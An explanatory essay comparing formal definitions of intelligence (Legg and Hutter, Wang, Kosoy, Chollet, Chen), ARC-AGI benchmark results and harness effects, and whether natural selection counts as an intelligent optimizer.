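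Leike and Hutter prove that a program using a table of stored answers can get as close as you like to AIXI's score. The program looks up what AIXI would do for some number of steps and then does anything, provided that rewards far in the future count for very little. Legg and Hutter had already considered lookup tables as an objection to their definition in 2007, because the philosopher Ned Block had used a giant table of answers as a counterexample to the Turing test. They replied that they didn't care whether an agent was efficient or "absurdly inefficient" if it could solve a huge range of problems.

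The score does penalize exhaustive search with real tries, at least in environments where delay reduces the reward. Suppose a clicking lock with 10,000 settings gives a reward of 1 if you open it on the first try, and the reward shrinks by 1% after each failed try. A thief who ignores the clicks and tries the settings in random order gets an average reward of about 0.01. The cleverer thief, who listens for the clicks and turns all the dials at once, needs at most ten tries and so gets at least 0.91. The score therefore rewards learning quickly from experience, but not using less computation.

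Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their definition, calling the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, adding them is superfluous because every agent already has them. If they aren't, adding them is wrong because it would be odd to deny that an unbelievably powerful future machine was intelligent. They also argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the rat would be more intelligent, since it gets the same results with fewer resources.

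They did consider efficiency an important goal for AI research, but thought it should be measured separately. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach. It relates a system's weighted score on a finite list of tasks to the energy the system uses. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead includes a term in the denominator of its measure to distinguish a lookup table from an algorithm that gives the same answers.

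### Intelligence as coping with shortage

Legg and Hutter criticized a definition of intelligence by Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University. Wang kept it in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has finite hardware, can't control what happens next, and may face new problems at any moment, each with its own deadline. By contrast, an ordinary computer program that needs three seconds to solve a problem usually gives no answer after two seconds and no better answer if given seven.

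In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang replies to Legg and Hutter that every theory idealizes, but a theory can't idealize away the feature that defines its subject. He argues that systems with limited resources work by different principles from systems with unlimited ones, and don't necessarily become more like them as their resources grow. If so, AIXI would be a poor guide to how a real mind should work, however closely we could approximate it. Hibbard found Wang's argument convincing and added that the universe itself is finite. But his own fix limits the size of the environments and not the agent's computation, so a giant lookup table would still do well.

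People in AI often complain that once a machine can do something, everyone stops saying that it takes intelligence. Wang concludes from his definition that people are right to stop. Before anyone has solved a problem, nobody has enough knowledge for it, so solving it takes intelligence. Once there is a known algorithm and a computer fast enough to run it, computation is enough.

On this definition, an agent can have a lot of optimization power without needing intelligence. The owner of the bicycle lock scores as many bits as a successful thief but already knows everything the task requires. Among systems that are short of knowledge and resources, one that adapts better will usually get better results, and so score more bits on the same task. But Wang doesn't measure adaptation by results. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of his definition but suggests that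 success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, which is closer to how we speak about animals and human experts.

Legg and Hutter seem right about the rat, since most people would call it about as clever as we are and remarkable for its size. But most people would also hesitate to call a giant table of answers intelligent, and a definition based only on success can't explain why.

### How rare a policy is

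Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, proposed a measure called *goal-directed intelligence* that combines Yudkowsky's bits with Legg and Hutter's weights. It takes a goal, in the form of a utility function, and beliefs about which environments are likely. It then compares the agent's policy with a random policy, produced by running a randomly typed program, where each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of coming up. The measure is based on the probability that the random policy would do at least as well as the agent's, on average over the environments.

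The answer, converted to bits, is Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes, with random programs as the baseline. Under this measure, bits and score no longer disagree in the example of A and B. If the goal is reward and the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, A has the higher average. Any policy that does as well as A also does better than B, so A has at least as many bits as B.

Kosoy's formal definition uses program length instead of probability, and makes two deductions:

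g = K(π′) − K(U) − D

Here π′ is the policy with the shortest program among those that do at least as well as the agent's. K(U) is the length of the goal's description, and D measures how far the beliefs depart from a universal weighting like Legg and Hutter's. One chooses the goal and beliefs that maximize g. The program's length is closely related to the probability of doing as well by chance, because a short program that does as well makes this more likely. The two measures can still differ if a great many longer programs also do as well.

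The deductions address the problem Hanson raised, that any behavior optimizes something. Even a man who sits in a chair all day succeeds if his goal is to sit there. Making a complicated policy count as a success in this way requires writing the whole policy into the goal, and K(U) then cancels whatever K(π′) adds. Dogmatic beliefs don't help either, since D grows as they depart from the universal weighting. An AIXI that does nothing because it expects acting to go badly gets hardly any bits, since "do nothing" is a very short program.

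Kosoy also claims that changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant number of bits. This is an improvement on a score that can move from near the bottom to near the top when the machine changes, but the constant can be large. If two agents are 10 bits apart and the constant is 20, another machine might reverse their order, so only large differences in g are very informative.

Perfect play in a game with simple rules is worth few bits if computation is unlimited, because a short program can find it by exhaustive search. Kosoy therefore has a second version that also counts the time and memory the policy π′ uses, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each doubling of time counts as one bit. Searching for a lock's code by trying all 10,000 settings in an exact model then adds about 13.3 bits, about as much as storing the code would add to the program's length.

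The penalty depends on the fewest resources needed to do at least as well as the agent, not on the resources the agent itself uses. Two agents with the same policy therefore get the same g, even if one uses more resources. This is close to an alternative Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008, which was to ask how much work it would take to match a system's results.

For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, intelligence under Kosoy's measure rises with optimization power by definition, as long as optimization power is measured on the policy. The person who said yes to the thirteenth note keeps all those bits, despite the outcome. When agents have different goals, the one with more optimization power can be less intelligent. Suppose one agent's goal takes 450 bits to state, and matching its performance takes a program of at least 500 bits. Another agent's goal takes 20 bits to state, and matching its performance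 takes at least 200. With equal beliefs, and D small enough to ignore, the first agent's policy is much rarer, but its g for its goal is only 500 − 450 = 50, while the second agent's is 200 − 20 = 180.

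## Intelligence as the ability to learn or to predict

Kosoy's measure gives two agents with the same policy the same score, even if one worked the policy out and the other had it built in. François Chollet, an AI researcher, would credit only the agent that worked it out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Under this definition, a system that needs more knowledge and practice to reach the same skill is less intelligent.

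### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet imagines an engineer who solves a task from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program. Nobody would call the program intelligent, because the engineer did all the thinking and the program can't solve any other task. Deep Blue is a larger example, since its programmers built their knowledge of chess into it.

Training data can also produce skill. A table could store a good response to each of many situations in a video game, and answer any new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. It would hardly generalize, but with enough data it could play any video game well. Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days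 to find reliable ways to beat it.

If the table and a human player reach the same result from the same position, they score the same number of bits. High optimization power on a task therefore doesn't show intelligence unless you also know what went into it. Chollet explains why people once took strong chess play as a sign of intelligence. Humans need general abilities such as planning and learning from books to get good at chess, so a strong human player probably has them. A machine can play well without them, so you can't infer them from its play.

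### The formula

In Chollet's setup, a system practices a task and then produces a *skill program*, which has to handle new situations without the system's help. Skill is a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of the system that produced it. The system's intelligence over a set of tasks is

I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω × θ × Σ<sub>C</sub> Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

P, E and GD are amounts of information, measured with Kolmogorov complexity and divided by the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. The terms are:

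- P, for priors, is the share of that shortest program that the system's built-in knowledge supplies.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that practice offers, added up step by step. If a system fails to absorb a lesson and needs it again, the lesson counts again, so E can exceed 1.
- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the share still missing when you have both the built-in knowledge and the simplest program that does perfectly in practice.
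- C is one possible course of practice, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the courses that lead to the required skill, so a system that learns the task half the time gets half the credit.
- θ is the required level of skill, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. Avg takes the average over all tasks T in the set.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with labeled points on a line. In practice, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. But the test point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest known point succeeds. (Chollet's wording describes generalization difficulty as the share that practice explains. His formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, which is what his argument needs.)

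Suppose the shortest adequate program for some task is 100 bits long, and the generalization difficulty is 0.4 for two systems that each start with 20 of those bits. The first system learns the other 80 bits the first time it meets them. Its priors and experience, as fractions of the program's length, add up to 1, so its ratio of generalization difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.4. The second system needs the same lessons repeated until its experience reaches 180 bits, so its priors and experience add up to 2 and its ratio is 0.2. A third system has all 100 bits built in. It is just as skilled, but it gets no credit because it has nothing left to generalize and its generalization difficulty is therefore zero.

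The formula gives zero to the owner of the bicycle lock, which seems right because the owner knew the code all along, but it also gives zero to every thief who opens a single lock. Once practice has revealed the code, the simplest program that worked during practice also works in the test, so a thief who listens for clicks scores no higher than one who tries settings at random. The better method would score higher only if the task were to open unfamiliar locks, and if the test locks differed from the practice locks in some way that the simplest successful program couldn't handle.

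Dividing by priors and experience resembles the ratio that Yudkowsky had trouble with, but the version above avoids the worst of the problem by fixing the level of skill. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, it is fair to prefer the one that needed less information. Chollet's other version uses the highest skill each system can reach, so the outputs can differ again. Neither version counts computation, though Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as further kinds of efficiency that one could add.

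Chollet accepts that the values ω are subjective, a kind of dependence that Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid. He would set them by what matters to humans, because he doubts that any intelligence is universal. For example, humans are good at packing shapes in two dimensions but very bad at it in four. They easily find short routes between cities, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

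One can accept the formula as a measure of something important but not as a definition of intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. An old doctor who learns slowly but still recognizes rare diseases seems intelligent to most people. On Chollet's definition, however, the diagnoses are evidence only of how well the doctor once learned.

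Under this definition, we can use optimization power to compare the intelligence of two systems only if they start with the same prior knowledge and get the same experience of a new task. The more intelligent system should then end up with more skill, and so usually with more bits of optimization.

### Massive trial and the price of o3

Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. Each task has a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule, such as mirroring the picture, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only "core knowledge" that humans seem to be born with, for example that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose.

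OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) puts the computing cost at about $3,460 per task. A cheaper run scored 75.7% at about $20 per task, so gaining the last 12 percentage points cost 172 times as much. The paper concludes that o3's score came from knowledge and computing power, which let it search effectively among possible solutions, and not from intelligence.

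Pfister and Jud's argument depends on two features of the tasks. Every rule is a combination of operations from a small fixed stock, and you can check a rule against the example pairs before you submit an answer. A program can therefore generate a huge number of candidate rules, most of them wrong, and keep one that fits the examples. With 100 operations, for instance, there are 100 million sequences of four. But most problems outside mathematics and games allow only one or a few real attempts. If you press the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, you spoil the drink. You can sometimes practice in a simulation, but Pfister and Jud point out that somebody has to understand the problem well enough to build one.

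They propose their own definition: an agent is more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. This is close to Yudkowsky's definition plus a penalty for knowledge, and it also leaves open how to weigh its parts.

Pfister and Jud seem right about the tasks, but their case about o3 is weaker. They rely on Chollet's explanation of what the model was doing internally, which is that it had to explore an enormous number of paths through possible programs. Brute-force programs won the early competitions with scores of only 20% to 30%, though they had limited computing power. o3 probably chose its candidates much better, and choosing candidates well is a large part of what Yudkowsky meant by intelligence.

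The cost per task has also fallen sharply. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per task, a result verified by ARC Prize, the foundation that now maintains the tests. It scored higher than o3 for less than a six-thousandth of the price. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 passed 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, at a negligible cost per task. So an objection based on cost alone no longer works, at least against these models.

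But the price per task can also be low because someone spent money on training beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The model would then need little or no learning during the test. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on grids of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI tasks use those colors, but nobody had told the model about them or named the test. In Chollet's terms, such training raises P and lowers GD, so a score of 98% at a low price may reflect less intelligence than it seems to.

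Pfister and Jud's description of the tasks also creates a problem for Chollet. If solving a task means finding the simplest rule that fits the examples, then the simplest program that fits them also passes the test. Generalization difficulty is then close to zero, so his formula gives hardly any credit for solving his own benchmark. He could answer that the simplest rule in terms of objects and symmetries may not be the shortest program on a computer without those concepts built in.

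### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tries to measure efficiency directly. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The score for a completed level is

S = (h/a)<sup>2</sup>

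where a is the number of moves the AI took and h is the number taken by a roughly median player among the people who completed that level on their first encounter with the game. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number. Later levels count more, and beating the human earns a small bonus, but the bonus can't lift the score for a game above the weighted share of levels completed.

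Scores depend on the choice of baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the rules at launch, when h came from the second-best of ten players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.25%. The foundation's April revision, which uses the easier median baseline, lists it at 0.50%.

The designers wanted random play to solve each level at most once in 10,000 attempts. Finishing such a level is worth at least 13.3 bits, as much as opening the bicycle lock. The opening levels can be easier, and random play wins one of them once in 355 attempts. Two systems that finish the same level get the same number of bits, and the score then distinguishes them by how many moves they took.

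Only moves that affect the game count toward the score. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, or try a million sequences in its own model of the game, without lowering its score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates efficiency in moves with efficiency in learning. The two overlap, but a player can also save moves by already knowing similar games or by searching extensively between moves. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* reports cost separately, plotting each score against the cost of the run.

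### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's next model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model does.

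| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the Standard harness, more thinking raised the score and lowered the cost, because Astra relied less on trial and error and so needed fewer moves and requests. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of thinking hardly mattered. TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to none. A player that keeps forgetting why it did things presumably has to use extra moves to work out the reasons again.

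TNW also corrects a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. Sol also benefits from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software retained the model's reasoning and condensed old context.

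Whether the higher figure is Astra's "real" score depends on whether we count memory as part of the system or as one of its resources. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. That seems reasonable, since we don't ask human players to forget their reasoning after every move. Scores obtained with software built for particular games can be very misleading. In one of the foundation's tests, a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

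No later result seems to have replaced these. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* gave the same two figures on 28 October 2026.

### Learning, prior knowledge or search?

There is fairly good evidence that Astra's score reflects learning. ARC Prize keeps most of the games private and designed them to differ from the public ones. It also checked that no two games were too alike, by testing whether one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. During play, Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of its state. In the Provider Adapter run, it used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quoted at the launch, praised how efficiently Astra learns to solve new environments.

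Prior knowledge probably plays a part as well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them from playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on and isn't direct evidence about Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but considered the robustness of its world-modeling the key unknown.

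Search is harder to assess because it happens inside the model and the score doesn't penalize it. The 96.7% score without extra reasoning suggests that long deliberation wasn't essential to Astra's result, but the search could already have happened during training.

Researchers disagree about which ability holds models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend more on perception than on planning. The foundation had concluded from the 97.1% result that perception wasn't the limiting factor, since the model could evidently read the grid once it had the right strategy. But that result only shows that perception was sufficient in one game, which isn't much evidence about the others.

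Chollet's definition can't settle the matter in practice, because nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexities in his formula or knows everything that a company put into its model. In 2019 he proposed a simpler rule, which is that a test should state the prior knowledge it assumes and nobody should use it to rate AI systems that have more. Rating models trained on many similar puzzles with such a test breaks that rule. Their scores still show that they can find rare winning sequences with few real moves, which is considerable optimization, but they don't show how efficiently the models learned to do it.

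The choice of resource matters here too. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game across the 55 games. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a commercial price and the second covers only energy, but humans would almost certainly still score far higher on intelligence per unit of energy.

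### A predictor that never acts

Learning is often useful because it improves prediction, and some people think intelligence is the ability to predict. Most people would probably call a machine extremely intelligent if it could correctly forecast anything you asked about, even if it had no goals, took no actions and kept its forecasts in a sealed file. Yet such a machine wouldn't steer the world toward any outcome, so it would have no optimization power over it. The idea is coherent, since AIXI contains a predictor of this kind, which could keep weighing possible environments without the part that chooses actions.

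Being able to predict events gives someone optimization power only if they can act on their predictions. If a gambler can foresee ten tosses of a fair coin, starts with $1 and stakes everything on each toss at even odds, they end up with $1,024. Someone who guessed each toss would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same, so the result counts as 10 bits of optimization power. If the casino refuses the bets, the gambler can still foresee the tosses but gets 0 bits. Some events can't be changed even when they are predicted accurately. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses centuries ahead but can't alter their timing.

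Defenders of Yudkowsky's definition can say that the machine has an unused capacity, as a chess master does while asleep, and that its forecasts would make it very effective if it had a goal and a way to act. This is plausible, but it means that the machine needs something besides the ability to forecast. It would have to compare possible actions by their forecast results and carry out the best one, and a machine can forecast well without doing that.

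### Six definitions compared

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looked for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between humans and AI. He took his criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace vague everyday concepts with precise ones. Under these criteria, a good replacement should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful for science and simple. The similarity can be partial. For example, zoologists made the category of fish more useful by excluding whales. But defining intelligence as a person's time over 100 meters would be too unlike the everyday concept, even though it would be exact and simple.

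Chen compared six definitions of intelligence: scoring well on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximizing reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. He judged that the prediction definition explains a lot and is practical to test, but doesn't explain how forecasts relate to behavior and its benefits. He therefore proposed the "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", which defines intelligence as the ability both to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

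On this definition, the machine with the sealed file has only half of what intelligence requires. The definition restores part of the link with optimization power, since someone who benefits from forecasts is usually steering toward outcomes they prefer. But it also brings back the problem of resources. A gambler with $1,000 gains a thousand times as much from the same ten forecasts as a gambler with $1, and this doesn't make the richer one more intelligent. To avoid this problem, we have to compare people with equal means, as with Yudkowsky's definition.

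Carnap's best-known case may be a reason not to look for a single definition of intelligence. He concluded that people who argued about "probability" were using the word for two concepts: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. He also concluded that no broader concept covered both. Predicting and steering could likewise be two separate concepts. "Intelligence" might then have two meanings, each applying to both humans and machines, whereas Chen wants one meaning for both.

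### Choosing what to compute

Another reply is that any real predictor does optimize something. It cannot consider everything, so it has to choose which hypotheses to test and which calculations to run, and that choice is itself optimization. Suppose a forecaster has a million candidate models of a storm, only one of which predicts it well, and enough time to run a thousand. A random selection would include the good model about once in a thousand attempts, so a forecaster whose selection reliably includes it has achieved about 10 bits of optimization, with its own computations as the search space.

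The reply works for any predictor with too little computing time to try everything. Among forecasters with the same data and computing time, the better ones tend to be better at choosing what to compute. But these bits measure control over calculations, and a forecaster can have many of them without influencing where the storm goes. They also aren't necessary for good prediction. A forecaster with enough time to run all million models and check each against the data doesn't have to choose among them, so it gets none of the 10 bits, even though it predicts the storm just as well.

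## Whether evolution counts as intelligent

Natural selection steers populations toward extremely improbable designs without forecasting anything, the opposite of a machine that forecasts perfectly but steers nothing. This makes it a good test of the definitions, because it should score highly on those based only on results but may not on those that also include resources, learning or foresight.

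### How selection works

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Suppose one beetle in a thousand is slightly darker than the rest, its offspring are dark too, and dark beetles leave 1% more offspring because birds tend to overlook them. After about 700 generations, half of the beetles will be dark. If a mutation then makes some of them even harder to see, it will spread in the same way.

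Evolution has no foresight. Mutations don't arise because they would be useful, and selection removes a variant that reproduces poorly today even if it would save the species from an ice age in a thousand years.

### An ordering that keeps changing

To score evolution in bits, we need a preference ordering, and the obvious one ranks designs by how well they reproduce. But that depends on their environment. In industrial England, dark peppered moths did better than pale ones on sooty trees, but pale moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner. The same dark moth's rank could therefore fall from near the top in one century to near the bottom in the next.

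*Natural selection. V* (2012) separates the two effects. It measures a population's average fitness on a logarithmic scale, m̄, and splits the change in each generation into two parts:

Δm̄ = J + Δ<sub>c</sub>m̄

J is the gain from selection, which is never negative. The other term covers whatever changes the fitness of the variants, such as mutation or a new climate, and it can easily cancel J. The population is also part of its own environment. If tall trees shade out short ones, selection favors height and makes a positive contribution in every generation, but once all the trees are tall, none of them gets more light than before.

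Natural selection therefore has an ordering only relative to an environment, which includes the other organisms in it. This is enough to score bacteria that evolve in a flask under constant conditions. Scoring the whole history of life requires choosing which environment's ordering to use, and the choice can change the result. Optimization can still occur when the ordering changes, just as car designers still optimize when buyers change their minds about what they want.

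### Powerful but stupid

Yudkowsky thinks evolution has a great deal of optimization power but little intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he wrote that human engineers, given 3.85 billion years and the chance to run 10<sup>44</sup> experiments, "would produce products overwhelmingly superior to biology".

Even so, evolution is much better than blind search. The best of 10<sup>44</sup> random candidates would score about 147 bits on average. Each DNA letter is one of four, so specifying it takes 2 bits, and 147 bits would specify about 73 letters. The genome of even a very simple free-living bacterium has hundreds of thousands of letters. Many could change without harm, but it is hard to believe that only 73 matter. Selection does better than blind search because it keeps successful candidates and modifies them.

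Evolution accumulates information slowly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. Even if every letter mattered, which is very unlikely, our lineage would have gained an average of only about 1.6 bits per year since life began.

Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor add in *Stupidity of Evolution* that evolution can reach only a very limited range of designs, because each step has to start from an existing organism and produce one that can survive. In a giraffe, for example, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs all the way down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. The route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and it grew longer as the neck did. An engineer could quickly reroute the nerve on paper, but selection would need a series of mutations that each left the giraffe able to swallow.

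Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, gives reasons to think that this part of the design space is larger than it looks. A genome works more like a set of instructions for cells than like a blueprint. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels don't need matching mutations, because they grow in response to the bone and to signals from the tissue around them. Small changes in when and where a gene is active can also make a whole structure grow in a new place. Researchers got fruit flies to grow eye-like structures with light-sensitive cells on their wings by activating a gene called *Eyeless* there. The flies couldn't see with them, so this is better evidence that evolution can make large changes than that the changes will be useful.

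Nobody can carry out Yudkowsky's comparison with engineers. In little more than a century, engineers have built aircraft that fly much faster than any bird, but no aircraft can heal itself or reproduce. His conclusion is plausible because engineers can do everything evolution does, including breeding and selecting, and can also reason about the results. However, the engineers in his comparison start with human brains and presumably some science, whereas natural selection started with neither. If prior knowledge counts as a resource, giving both sides equal time and equal experiments doesn't give them equal resources.

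### Bits per generation

Biologists have tried to measure how quickly selection accumulates information. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes an early result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who found that the number of deaths needed for selection to spread a variant through a whole population doesn't depend on how strong the selection is. Motoo Kimura later pointed out that this number, called the "cost of natural selection", is exactly the information gained. If a variant starts in one individual out of 1,024, spreading it to the whole population gains 10 bits. In the simplest case, this takes deaths equal to about seven times the population size, whether they happen over a hundred generations or ten thousand.

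The rate also depends on how organisms reproduce. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* reports that the physicist David MacKay showed that species can gain information through selection faster when reproduction mixes parents' genes (recombination) than when they reproduce without mating.

A simplified example shows why. A population has several million members, each with a genome of 10,000 sites. Each site is good or bad at random, so the average individual has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50. Only the better half of each generation reproduces, and there are no new mutations.

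Without sex, offspring are copies of their parents. After 20 generations, the survivors all descend from the best millionth of the original population. They have about 5,250 good sites and score a little over 20 bits relative to random genomes, or about one bit per generation. Soon only one type is left, and further progress requires new mutations.

With sex, a child inherits each site at random from one parent or the other. Good sites from different families can come together in one individual, and each generation supplies new combinations to select from. After 20 generations, the average individual has about 5,630 good sites and scores about 120 bits. That is almost six times as many bits as without sex, for the same number of deaths. This result assumes that each good site helps regardless of the others. If some sites help only in particular combinations, mixing also breaks up good combinations,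 and the advantage shrinks or disappears.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit that doesn't require sites to act independently. They imagine the same population evolving many times, with selection and without it. Mutation and chance operate in both cases. The information D is the difference between the two sets of possible results, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In effect, they use evolution without selection as the baseline, which is much more natural than shuffled atoms. The limit on how much D can grow in one generation is

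ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

N is the number of individuals, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. C, the cost of selection, measures how much the actual parents differ from parents chosen by a fair lottery, and ⟨C⟩ is its expected value. If only the better half reproduces, C is one bit. If half of the population has a variant that gives it 1% more offspring, C is about 0.000018 bits. An asexual population of 10,000 could gain at most 0.18 bits in that generation, and a sexual one at most 0.36.

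These are upper limits, and the real gain can be much lower. D also includes control over how much the members of a population differ from one another, which may not affect what a typical organism is like. Hledík and colleagues prove that selection can't put more information into the organisms' traits than into their genomes, or more into their genomes than into the state of the population. They also find that selection yields the most information for a given cost when it acts weakly on many sites, as it seems to do for many traits. The proof covers standard models of a population of constant size.

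D measures how far selection has pushed a population, not how good the result is, so it isn't quite optimization power. It can also fall. Random mutation keeps destroying information, so a population needs some selection just to keep the information it already has.

### Evolution as a kind of learning

In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a theory of "evolvability" that treats evolution as a restricted form of machine learning. In his model, an organism must respond correctly to combinations of signals from its surroundings. A population can try a moderate number of variants in each generation, and the only feedback on a variant is how well it does on average over many situations. Valiant asked which response rules could evolve this way in a feasible number of generations.

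In Valiant's theory, if each signal is on or off with equal probability, evolution can reach the rule "respond only if all of these signals are on". It can't reach "respond if an odd number of these signals are on" when there are many signals to choose from. A variant that uses all but one of the right signals does no better than guessing, so selection has no partial improvements to favor. An ordinary learner who sees individual examples with the right answers can work out this second rule with simple algebra. The theory therefore supports both sides of the debate over whether evolution is intelligent, because evolution does learn, but from much poorer feedback than a student gets.

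Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can also learn to produce more useful variation. Selection changes how organisms develop, and development determines which variations are likely to arise next, so past selection could make future variation less random, much as experience improves a person's guesses. *Evolutionary Connectionism* compares this to a brain, whose cleverness lies in the connections between neurons rather than in the neurons themselves. The way genes regulate one another could likewise store what a lineage has learned.

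Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested this idea in a simulation. Each organism had a network of genes that turned an embryonic pattern into an adult one. Its fitness depended on how close the adult pattern was to a target, which changed periodically. The targets came from a family of eight, all built from the same parts, like insects with or without wings, antennae and a tail. The population evolved under only three of them.

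The researchers then fixed the evolved networks, started them from random embryonic patterns, and looked at which adults they produced. At the start of the experiment the networks had no bias among 4,096 possible patterns, so they would have hit one of the eight family members only about once in 512 tries. What they produced after evolving depended on the conditions:

- When the target changed too quickly or too slowly, the networks failed to pick up what the three targets had in common.
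- With a suitable rate of change, they could memorize the three targets and reproduce those.
- With random noise in the environment, or a fitness cost for connections between genes, they also produced members of the family that the population had never met.

Engineers use the same methods, noisy training data and a penalty for complexity, to stop neural networks from memorizing their examples. Kouvaris and colleagues predicted their results from this analogy, which makes their explanation more convincing than one made up afterward. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, had found a similar effect in simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules. Populations whose goals kept changing, but always combined the same subgoals, adapted quickly to new combinations of those subgoals.

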